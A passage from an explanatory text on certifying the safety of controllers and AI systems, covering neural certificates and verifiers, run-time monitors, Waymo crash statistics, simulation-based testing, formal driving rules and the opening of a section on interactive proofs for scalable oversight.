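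Both kinds of function assume that the controller and the state determine what happens next. Gusts of wind and other random disturbances call for a supermartingale certificate, named after a random quantity whose expected future value never exceeds its present one. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use such certificates for reach-avoid tasks, in which the system has to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. Their certificate V must satisfy four inequalities:

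V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere in the region

V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state

V(x) ≥ β at every unsafe state

𝒢V(x) < 0 at every state outside the goal and the unsafe set

𝒢V(x) is the expected rate of change of V at x. For a system with one state variable, average velocity f and noise of strength g, it equals f·V′ + ½g²·V″. The second term accounts for the noise, which raises the average of V wherever its graph curves upwards.

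These inequalities imply that the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β. The system must eventually reach either the goal or an unsafe state, because until then V falls on average at least at some fixed rate, and it cannot go below zero. The unsafe set includes the edge of the region, so the system cannot leave the region without entering an unsafe state. V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so its expected value at the end is at most 1. Let q be the probability that the system ends in an unsafe state. V is at least β there and at least 0 at the goal, so its expected value at the end is at least qβ. Hence qβ ≤ 1, and q ≤ 1/β. Guaranteeing a success probability of 95% requires β = 20, and guaranteeing a failure probability of at most one in a million requires β = 1,000,000.

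### Finding a function and checking a region

Neural certificates usually come from a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the certificate, and often the controller too, on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever an inequality fails. The verifier then searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state that violates an inequality. It serves as the checker, though it is usually a large program. If it finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, or when time runs out. Without that proof, the certificate may fit the training data but fail elsewhere in the region.

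The verifier covers the region with bounds that each hold for a whole range of states, like those in Marzari and colleagues' survey. Suppose it has to show that F(x) = x² − x + 0.6 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each term separately. Here x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so F is at least −0.4, which doesn't prove that F is positive. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits the range and bounds each part separately. From 0 to 0.5, F is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so that half passes. From 0.5 to 1, the bound is 0.25 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.15, so the verifier splits this half again. Both quarters pass, with bounds of 0.1 and about 0.16, which completes the proof.

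Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for neural networks, gets tighter bounds. It encloses each curved operation between two straight lines and tracks how those lines depend on the input. In the example, x² is never less than x − 0.25. Substituting this gives F ≥ x − 0.25 − x + 0.6 = 0.35, the true minimum, without any splitting. For a neural network, the program carries such lines backwards from the output to the input, much as the kernel worked backwards through a packet filter. It usually bounds one formula for the whole control loop, such as V(x) − V(next state), where the next state depends on the controller and the physics.

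α,β-CROWN first tries to refute the claim by searching for a counterexample, which is often quick. If the search fails, it computes bounds once for the whole region and begins to split only if they are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time. If the time limit arrives before every piece has passed, the result is inconclusive.

According to Li and colleagues, training on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the resulting network may be hard to verify even if it is correct. The learner can instead train on the verifier's bounds, adjusting the network until the bounds prove the inequalities. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

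### Why each extra state variable costs so much

The number of pieces or test points needed to cover a region grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a plain grid. Suppose every variable runs from 0 to 1 and the quantity in the inequality changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the verifier tests points c/L apart, the quantity changes by at most about c between neighbours, so a margin of about c at the test points covers the gaps. With d variables, the grid needs about (L/c)ᵈ points, while following one trajectory of unit length needs only about L/c.

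With L/c = 100, the grid needs 10,000 points for a system with two variables and 10¹² for one with six. At a million tests per second, the first grid takes a hundredth of a second and the second takes more than 11 days. The trajectory needs about 100 points in both cases.

Branch and bound does much better than a uniform grid because it can use large pieces wherever an inequality holds by a wide margin. It still has to cover the whole region, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially too.

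By the zero-failure bound, an overseer needs about 3/p clean rollouts to support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, regardless of how many variables the system has. But rollouts bound only the failure rate averaged over the starting states that the tester draws. A valid barrier function rules out failure from every starting state, which no number of clean rollouts can do. A supermartingale certificate also gives only a probability, but one that holds for each starting state separately. Rollouts and certificates usually rely on the same equations of motion, which may not match the real machine.

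### Hard guarantees in up to five dimensions

Kong and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to certify stochastic systems of increasing size. Their first method divides the region into pieces, uses interval arithmetic to bound the worst violation of each inequality on each piece, and trains on the sum of these bounds. When the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid throughout the region and needs no separate verification step. During training, the program splits the pieces with the worst violations and merges neighbouring pieces that satisfy the inequalities by a comfortable margin.

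Their second method, scenario-based training, samples random states instead of dividing up the region. It takes a certificate already trained in the ordinary way and adjusts only the last layer's weights to make β as large as possible while satisfying the inequalities at every sampled state. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even with a million constraints.

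The test systems were an inverted pendulum with an existing neural controller and a family of systems based on geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows with the size of each variable. The family is convenient because its equations keep the same form as variables are added. The hard guarantees are for a 95% probability of success. The sampled method satisfies the inequalities at every state it draws, and ε is an upper limit on the probability that a new draw violates one.

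| System | State variables | Hard guarantee: time | Hard guarantee: pieces | Sampled, 1 million states: time | Sampled: success probability | Sampled: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 423 s | 9,227 | 30 s | 99.7% | 0.000056 |
| Brownian family | 2 | 14 s | 607 | 92 s | 99.9991% | 0.00013 |
| Brownian family | 3 | 640 s | 7,319 | 93 s | 99.991% | 0.00013 |
| Brownian family | 4 | 4,241 s | 61,228 | 31 s | 99.991% | 0.000056 |
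| Brownian family | 5 | 114,282 s | 342,208 | 31 s | 99.9% | 0.000056 |
| Brownian family | 10 | not run | not run | 94 s | 99.9994% | 0.00013 |

The hard guarantee took 14 seconds with two variables and nearly 32 hours with five. Growth from row to row is uneven, partly because the certificates for four and five variables had a smaller second layer than those for two and three. The method was still an advance on an earlier one by Neustroev and colleagues, which trains first and verifies afterwards. That method was faster on the pendulum, at 129 seconds, but ran out of memory on the three-variable system after creating 434,186 pieces. Adaptive splitting also saved much work, since a uniform grid with 342,208 cells in five dimensions would have only about 13 cells along each side.

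Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems with two or three variables. One was a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forward for forward flight. The controller had to take it safely from near-hover to forward flight, and the state variables were airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor angle. Training took almost 23 hours and used 167,411 pieces. Training for a chaotic system, the Lorenz equations with added noise, took about four hours. Both systems have three variables, like the Brownian system that took under 11 minutes with a given controller, so the time depends on more than the number of variables.

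For each of these four systems, the certificate guarantees success with probability at least 95%. When Kong and colleagues simulated the same controllers with random noise (Monte Carlo simulation), every run succeeded. Training stopped once the certificate met the 95% target, so the difference between the two results does not show how loose the certificates are. They do not report the number of runs, but 59 runs without a failure would be enough to support a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and 405 would reduce the chance of error to one in a billion.

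Small simulated systems are therefore far from the point where a certificate saves time. The 32-hour certificate would be faster than 59 rollouts only if each rollout took more than half an hour, and a computer can simulate a run of a five-variable equation in well under a second. The extra computing time gives the overseer a guarantee for every starting state, including parts of the starting region that random runs would rarely sample. If an average over starting states is enough, rollouts take much less time.

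The advantage of certificates over rollouts grows as the target gets stricter, because the number of rollouts needed rises in proportion to 1/p. Kong and colleagues ran the hard method only at 95%, so their results do not show how much more computation it would need at 99.9999%. The inequalities change little, since only β gets larger, but a certificate that must rise from 1 to a million may need finer pieces near the unsafe states.

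### What a sampled guarantee leaves open

Scenario-based training took about a minute and a half even with ten variables, and on a single processor thread. Its cost does not depend on the number of state variables. The required number of samples is

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + m)/ε

where m is the number of weights in the last layer, ε is the share of exceptions allowed and δ is the chance that the sample was misleading. Kong and colleagues set δ to one in a billion. The times in the table fit this pattern. The runs that took about 30 seconds had certificates with 16 neurons in the second layer, and those that took over 90 seconds had 64. This also suggests that the times cover the linear program and not the ordinary training before it.

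When Kong and colleagues skipped the last step and kept the last layer from ordinary training, the certificate violated an inequality at at least one sampled state in every case.

The guarantee is weaker than the success probabilities in the table might suggest. For the ten-variable system, it means that, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the four inequalities hold except on a set of states that the sampling procedure would hit with probability at most 0.00013. The 99.9994% success probability follows, even at that confidence, only if the inequalities also hold on that set, which nobody has checked.

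Every successful trajectory may still have to cross a set with such a small probability. The region in the ten-variable test runs from −100 to 100 in each variable, and the goal is a central cube from −25 to 25. A band around the goal that extends to 42 in each direction takes up about 0.42¹⁰, or 0.00017, of the region's volume. Kong and colleagues drew 70% of their samples from outside the starting, goal and unsafe sets, so a sample lands in this band with probability of about 0.00012, which is within the allowance. Every starting state lies outside the band, so every successful trajectory has to cross it. V could fail to decrease at every point in the band without contradicting the theorem, and the argument for 1 − 1/β would then no longer hold.

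The theorem does not rule out such a failure, though it would be strange for a smooth network that satisfied the inequalities at a million sampled states, including any in the band. The band can be much wider in high dimensions. With two variables, a band of exceptions with the same probability could also surround the goal, but it would be only about 0.03 units wide, compared with 17 in the ten-variable test. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing the method as a principled way to verify high-dimensional systems that allows a small chance of violation.

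Rollouts, by contrast, directly test how often the controller succeeds from randomly drawn starting states. About 500,000 runs of the ten-variable system without a failure would support a failure rate below 6 in a million with 95% confidence. An overseer who needs a number for a high-dimensional system can defend this one more easily, although the runs may take longer than 94 seconds.

### Checking only where the system is about to go

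Henzinger and colleagues have another way to avoid checking the certificate over the whole region. Their run-time monitor checks it only in states the system could reach soon. A satellite visits only a tiny part of its possible states, so a full verification mostly checks states it will never enter. Nobody knows in advance which states it will visit, but it can reach only a limited set in the next few seconds.

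At each observation, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. This requires the equations of motion and the limits on the controls, such as the maximum thrust, but not access to the controller's internals. A verifier then checks the certificate's inequalities throughout that region. If they fail anywhere in it, the monitor raises a warning and can hand control to a fail-safe, such as a simple backup controller.

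The monitor has to warn early enough for the fail-safe to work. Let Δ be the time between observations and h the time the fail-safe needs, for example to stop a vehicle. Each check must look ahead by 2Δ + h and finish in less than Δ. A check that starts at time t delivers its result before t + Δ, and the system relies on that result until the next one arrives, which may be almost at t + 2Δ. The fail-safe must still have h left at that point. If checks take longer than Δ, the monitor can run several in parallel and look further ahead.

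A barrier function B built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can be fast to check. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear, so the state space divides into pieces on which the verifier has only linear inequalities to check. The monitor first checks whether the reachable region touches an unsafe state, and stops if it does not. Otherwise, it searches along the line from the current state to the unsafe one for a point where B = 0. It checks the piece containing that point, then moves outwards through reachable neighbouring pieces, each differing from the previous one in whether a single unit is active.

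Henzinger and colleagues tested this in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. The state has six variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. They compared the monitor with SEEV, a tool that verifies this kind of barrier function over the whole region. The table gives the monitor's average time per step when it checks 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead.

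| Barrier network | Full verification | Result | Monitor, per step | Runs with a warning (of 323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | 50 s | valid | 4.1 ms | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | 253 s | valid | 8.2 ms | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | over 2 hours | no result | 4.0 ms, or 7.8 ms with a warning | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | 6 s | invalid | 4.4 ms, or 8.9 ms with a warning | 181 |

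For the two valid certificates, full verification soon takes less computing than the monitor. At 4.1 milliseconds per step, the monitor has used 50 seconds of computing after about 12,400 steps, or 21 minutes of flight. For the four-layer network, the break-even point comes after 51 minutes. A fleet would reach these points sooner, since one full verification covers every satellite with the same controller. The eight-layer network can't be compared this way because full verification did not finish, but the monitor still caught violations.

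A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that the satellite would have become unsafe. When the monitor looks further ahead, it has to check a larger region and finds faults more often. With the invalid 16-layer certificate, it gave a warning in 5 of the 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues point out that even an incorrect certificate may be good enough for part of the state space, but an operator whose fail-safe needs 20 seconds would have had to abandon more than half of these approaches.

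The average check times all stayed below 16 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds available, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average cannot show. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system moving close to the edge of the certified region may have many more pieces to check, and that a fail-safe may not always react in time there. They also used a linearised model of the orbits, which makes the reachable region easier to compute.

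A valid certificate can also be used at run time in a safety filter, which Wang and colleagues describe as a supervisor for an ordinary controller. At each step, the filter uses the certificate to check whether the proposed action would keep the system in the safe set. If not, it substitutes a fallback action or, in a gentler version, the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The guarantee depends on the certificate and the fallback, not on the ordinary controller, so an engineer can retrain that controller and reuse the original verification many more times. However, the filter may interfere with the task, and one that switches between two controllers can make the motion jerky.

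### How far to trust the verifiers

The computation a hard guarantee requires also depends on the verifier, and verifiers are improving. An annual competition compares them on standard problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

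One set of 12 problems consisted of neural safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Unlike most problems in the competition, they required a proof for the whole state space, not just a small neighbourhood of a data point. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six, within time limits that averaged roughly a minute and a half. This is much shorter than the 32 hours for five variables in Kong and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differ. The competition's certificates were already trained, their networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and they concerned safety without random noise, so the tools did not have to bound the second derivatives in 𝒢V.

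The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems and was one of three tools that solved the whole certificate set. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Verifiers therefore now take much less work to build, but an overseer needs a reason to believe a verifier's results, because the verifier is part of the trusted base.

Ladner and colleagues list eight tools in the competition that gave incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, α,β-CROWN once, and the newcomer Agate 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. Vibecheck is not on the list. Rounding is another difficulty because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the network runs with limited precision. This year the organisers tightened their rules so that a counterexample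 that works only because of a rounding tolerance can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once. A claim that no counterexample exists comes with no evidence that is as easy to check, so the overseer has to trust the verifier or repeat its work with another one. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a longer-term goal, that the competition require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds. A small program could then check the proof, as BCF's checker does for proofs from the solver cvc5.

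Training on bounds produces most of what such a proof needs. Kong and colleagues' program finishes with a certificate and a list of pieces on which simple interval bounds establish every inequality. An overseer given both could recompute the bounds once for each of the 342,208 pieces and confirm that the pieces cover the region, without repeating the training. Kong and colleagues do not time this step separately, but it should take far less than 32 hours, because training recomputes the bounds repeatedly as the network changes.

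## Driverless cars: road miles, simulation and formal driving rules

Kong and colleagues' controllers ran in simulation and had at most ten state variables. A driverless car has to deal with other drivers, pedestrians and roadworks, and nobody has equations for how they all behave. Developers have therefore relied heavily on rollouts, on real roads and in simulators. Road rollouts now total hundreds of millions of miles, which is enough to see what rollouts can establish at scale and what they miss.

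### Deaths, injuries and 271 million miles

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the zero-failure bound to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

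This case requires the least driving because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars instead had 20% fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement at the same confidence. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same comparison for reported injuries takes only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

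By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It drove most of those miles as a taxi service, so passengers helped pay for the driving and other road users shared the risk. The evidence came after release, too late to inform the decision that Kalra and Paddock had in mind.

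Even this distance is too short to support the claim for deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of none would fall just short of 95% confidence. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles, while Waymo drives mainly on city streets. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

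The data on injuries are much stronger. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its moving cars was involved and anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the federal safety regulator. Its benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises that benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

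Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. The human rate includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed much less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results varied a lot between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less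 Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the robotaxis did worse than human drivers in Austin.

Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco. The institute counted all crashes serious enough for a police report, but only up to 2024, so the two figures need not match. Still, the difference is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than the exact percentage for any one city.

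All these figures pool many versions of the software. Inferring safety from mileage assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Both change in Waymo's case, the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison. It decides whether a new version is safe enough by other means, including simulation, and later uses the road record to check that this process works.

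### A good average and a closed lane

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

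Waymo paused its freeway service in May because its cars were entering closed work zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company told federal regulators in June of more than a dozen such entries. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the service from late July, but its cars kept entering work zones.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still small. The November incidents also caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as injury crashes on any road.

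Even when a rare situation does cause crashes, it can barely change the average crash rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one mile in a million runs through a closed work zone, and that the cars have an injury crash in one of every ten such miles. Nobody would let a car that dangerous into a work zone, yet these crashes would add only 0.1 per million miles to the overall rate. Waymo's figure would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, and the reported reduction would fall from 82% to 80%.

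Suppose one mile in a million is in a work zone and the cars had no crashes there. In 271 million miles, they would have driven only 271 miles in work zones, and the zero-failure bound would support only a crash rate below about 1.1% per mile. That limit is almost 3,000 times the human average in Waymo's benchmark. To learn about work zones, a tester has to send the cars into many more of them than ordinary driving would.

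### Sampling dangerous situations more often

In a simulator, the tester can make dangerous situations as common as they like. The crash rate in such a test is far too high, so the tester corrects it by giving each run a weight:

weight = (probability of the situation on the road) / (probability of the situation in the test)

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs. This method, called importance sampling, gives the same answer on average as ordinary sampling, provided the test includes every situation in which the car could crash.

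Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The car then crashes on average once per million trips. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating a failure rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 observed failures, which in this example would require about 96 million ordinary simulated trips.

The tester instead makes the cut-in happen on half of the trips. One trip in 200 now ends in a crash, so 96 crashes take only 19,200 trips. Each crash has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000, and the estimate is

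96 × (1/5,000) / 19,200 = 1 in a million

The answer is the same, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

This saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. If the car also meets a closed work zone on one trip in 100,000 and crashes in a tenth of them, its true crash rate doubles. A tester who has thought only of cut-ins has made work zones rarer in the test, since they can now occur only on the half of the trips without a cut-in. There is only about a 1% chance that the 19,200 trips include a work-zone crash, so the measured rate will almost certainly be half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error margin.

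Real traffic has too many kinds of danger for a tester to list by hand. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose when the surrounding cars should do something dangerous, and what they should do. Most moments in ordinary driving carry no information about crashes, so they trained the network only on moments in which a manoeuvre could matter. They took the probabilities for the weights from data on normal driving. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and reported that their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

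A 100,000-fold reduction would cut the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for to 110,000, but those miles would measure how often the car crashes in simulated traffic. If real drivers behave differently, or the simulated sensors are more accurate than real ones, more runs will make the estimate of the simulated crash rate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

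A tester can correct for a simulator's errors by running some trials both in the simulator and for real, from the same starting conditions. The tester then averages the results of many simulated runs and adds the average difference (real minus simulated) from the paired trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes SureSim, a method for testing robots that works this way.

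Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds only in the simulator six times and only in reality once. Its real success rate in those trials is therefore 5 percentage points lower than its simulated rate, so the corrected estimate is 85%. The standard error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 points for 100 real trials alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 90 more real trials. A simulator that was always wrong by the same amount would save even more trials, because the precision of the correction depends on how consistent the difference is, not how large it is.

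Matching a simulated trial to a real one is often difficult, and Chen and Weng's own method does without pairs. It tests each possible value μ of the robot's true success rate by betting against it. The tester starts with a wealth of 1, and each real trial changes it:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − μ))

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the stake, which the tester must choose before seeing the result. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester therefore rejects any μ for which the wealth reaches 20. The remaining values form what Chen and Weng call a performance certificate, an interval that contains the true rate with 95% confidence. This certificate comes from trials and is not a proof that a checker can confirm.

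The simulators only help to choose the stakes. If μ = 0.5 and the simulators predict a 75% success rate, the best stake is 1. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and the tester can reject a success rate of 50% after eight successes in a row. If they predict 95%, the best stake is 1.8. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.9, so five in a row are enough, but a failure cuts the wealth to a tenth.

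A bad simulator leads to bad bets, which widen the interval but do not invalidate it. The method uses a set of simulators and gives more weight to those that best predict the real results. The guarantee holds at every moment, so the tester can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

In tests on synthetic data and three kinds of robot, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so narrowing the intervals this much with real trials alone would take roughly four times as many. The improvement was 32% with 30 trials or fewer and only 10% with ten or fewer. Deliberately biased simulators still narrowed the intervals by 23% on average, but the results varied so widely that they probably did harm in some cases.

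For very rare failures, though, this method cannot reduce the number of real trials. Let μ now be a failure rate. The stake is capped so that the wealth never becomes negative, and at that cap a trial without a failure multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − μ). Reaching a wealth of 20 therefore takes about 3/μ trials without a failure, the same as the zero-failure bound. Betting against the human fatality rate would still take 275 million miles, however good the simulators are.

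### A safe distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that mileage was the wrong kind of evidence for the part of the software that decides how to drive. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, which they estimated would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate. Any change to the driving decisions would change how other drivers react, so the developer would have to drive those miles again. The three, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

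The best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one ahead:

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at B at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

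Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During its response time, the rear car covers 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 metres per second. It then needs 70.2 metres to stop, while the front car needs 39.1. The safe distance is 12.9 + 70.2 − 39.1, or 44 metres.

If the rear car starts to respond whenever the gap falls below d, it will stop in time as long as the front car brakes no harder than B. This rule is a barrier function worked out by hand, and it holds for every pair of speeds. The car can check it many times per second, since each check takes only a few multiplications. If a developer replaces the entire driving policy, the proof still applies as long as the new policy obeys the rule.

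The proof assumes that the car detects the vehicle ahead and measures both speeds and the gap correctly. It also assumes that the brakes and road surface always allow a deceleration of b, and that the front car never decelerates faster than B, as it might if it ran into a wall. If a wet road reduces b from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to about 62 metres, and a car that keeps only 44 will hit the stopped car ahead at nearly 12 metres per second, or 27 miles per hour.

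The theorem rules out all collisions only if other drivers follow similar rules. Otherwise, a car that keeps the required distance can still be hit from behind, and the theorem establishes only that the car was not to blame under the rules' definition.

This distinction matters for Waymo's results. Its injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. These 88 crashes made up almost half of all its injury crashes. The safe-distance rule applies only to those where the Waymo was the car behind, and Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

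Engineers can avoid relying on bad assumptions by choosing cautious values for b and B, but this makes the gaps longer, and other drivers will cut into them. The rule also doesn't check whether a lane is open, so a car could keep the required distance from the one ahead and still follow it into a construction closure.

Engineers still have to test whether the assumptions hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this for perception, but argue that perception takes much less work to test than driving decisions. Engineers can run new perception software on old recordings, because the new software's decisions do not change what the car sees in them. They also propose using several sensing systems that fail independently, so that each needs far less testing than a single system would.

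### Whether a proof about a model can replace testing

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of argument to AI systems in general. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. This verifier combines the roles of prover and checker, which proof-carrying code separates. The guarantees can range in strength from test results, through bounds on probability, to full proofs.

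Responsibility-Sensitive Safety fits this pattern, with a very small world model. The model includes cars' positions, speeds and braking limits, but not ice, faded lane markings or police officers stopping traffic.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objected that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusion applies to the physical world only as far as the model does. For the dangers that worry people most, such as a new pathogen, Dickson argued that nobody could build an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions well enough to use it. In this view, better theorem provers would not help much, because the difficulty lies in the biology and the measurements.

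Supporters can reply that a safety proof does not need an accurate prediction. The safe-distance formula allows for the driver ahead braking at any rate up to B, and a model can treat other unknowns in the same way. The system can also monitor whether conditions stay within the model's limits and hand control to a simple fallback if they do not. This works for a car that can pull over, but it helps much less when the harm is irreversible before the monitor detects a problem, or when the monitor depends on the same faulty perception as the controller.

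A second reply is that simulated tests also rely on a world model and cover less of it than a proof does. This is true, but driving on real roads needs no model of physics or of other drivers, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in one. Before Waymo's cars return to California's freeways, the state wants the company to show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A proof could cover much of the response, but testing is needed to find out whether the cars recognise a row of cones at night.

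Allowing for every unknown can also leave a controller with a guarantee for only a small range of conditions. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, measured this for a cart balancing a pole and for a quadrotor. They started from a region of states in which a Lyapunov function guaranteed safety under a simplified model. They then trained a neural controller on increasingly difficult simulated scenarios and enlarged the region as long as random simulations found no violation.

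The final regions had 6 times the volume of the mathematically certified ones for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. With the usual four state variables for a cart and pole and 12 for a quadrotor, both regions grew by a similar factor in each direction, about 1.6. The controllers also worked on physical hardware, even with strong disturbances. To get the larger regions, Curcio and colleagues give up a proof and accept a small probability of failure in a randomly drawn scenario.

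Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has made the main public investment in guaranteed safe AI, setting aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. The plan was for an AI system to help build the world model and the proofs, and for a "gatekeeper" to let other AI systems act only within verified limits. Early grants went largely to the mathematics and software for writing such models. A city street would be a demanding test for these tools, since Kong and colleagues needed 32 hours to certify a system with five variables whose equations they already knew.

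## Interactive proofs that need few expensive judgements

A formula can state how far a car should stay from the one ahead, but no formula states whether a company's records show that it broke the law. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that reads hundreds of pages of such records and reports which laws the company violated. A legal expert could check the report by reading all the records, but few overseers could pay for that every time the model answers, so they need a check that takes very little of the expert's time.

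Interactive proofs can sometimes provide one. The kernel has to judge a packet filter from its proof alone, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof can ask the prover questions and choose some of them at random. A prover that makes a false claim will then almost certainly eventually assert something the verifier can see is false.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sumcheck protocol is a simple example, and many larger interactive proofs contain it. Let

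g(x, y) = x + y − xy

which is 0 when x and y are both 0, and 1 when either or both are 1. The prover claims that the values of g at the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 3. The verifier could easily add four numbers, but the same steps work for a formula with 30 variables, whose sum has more than a billion terms. All the arithmetic uses remainders on division by a large prime p.

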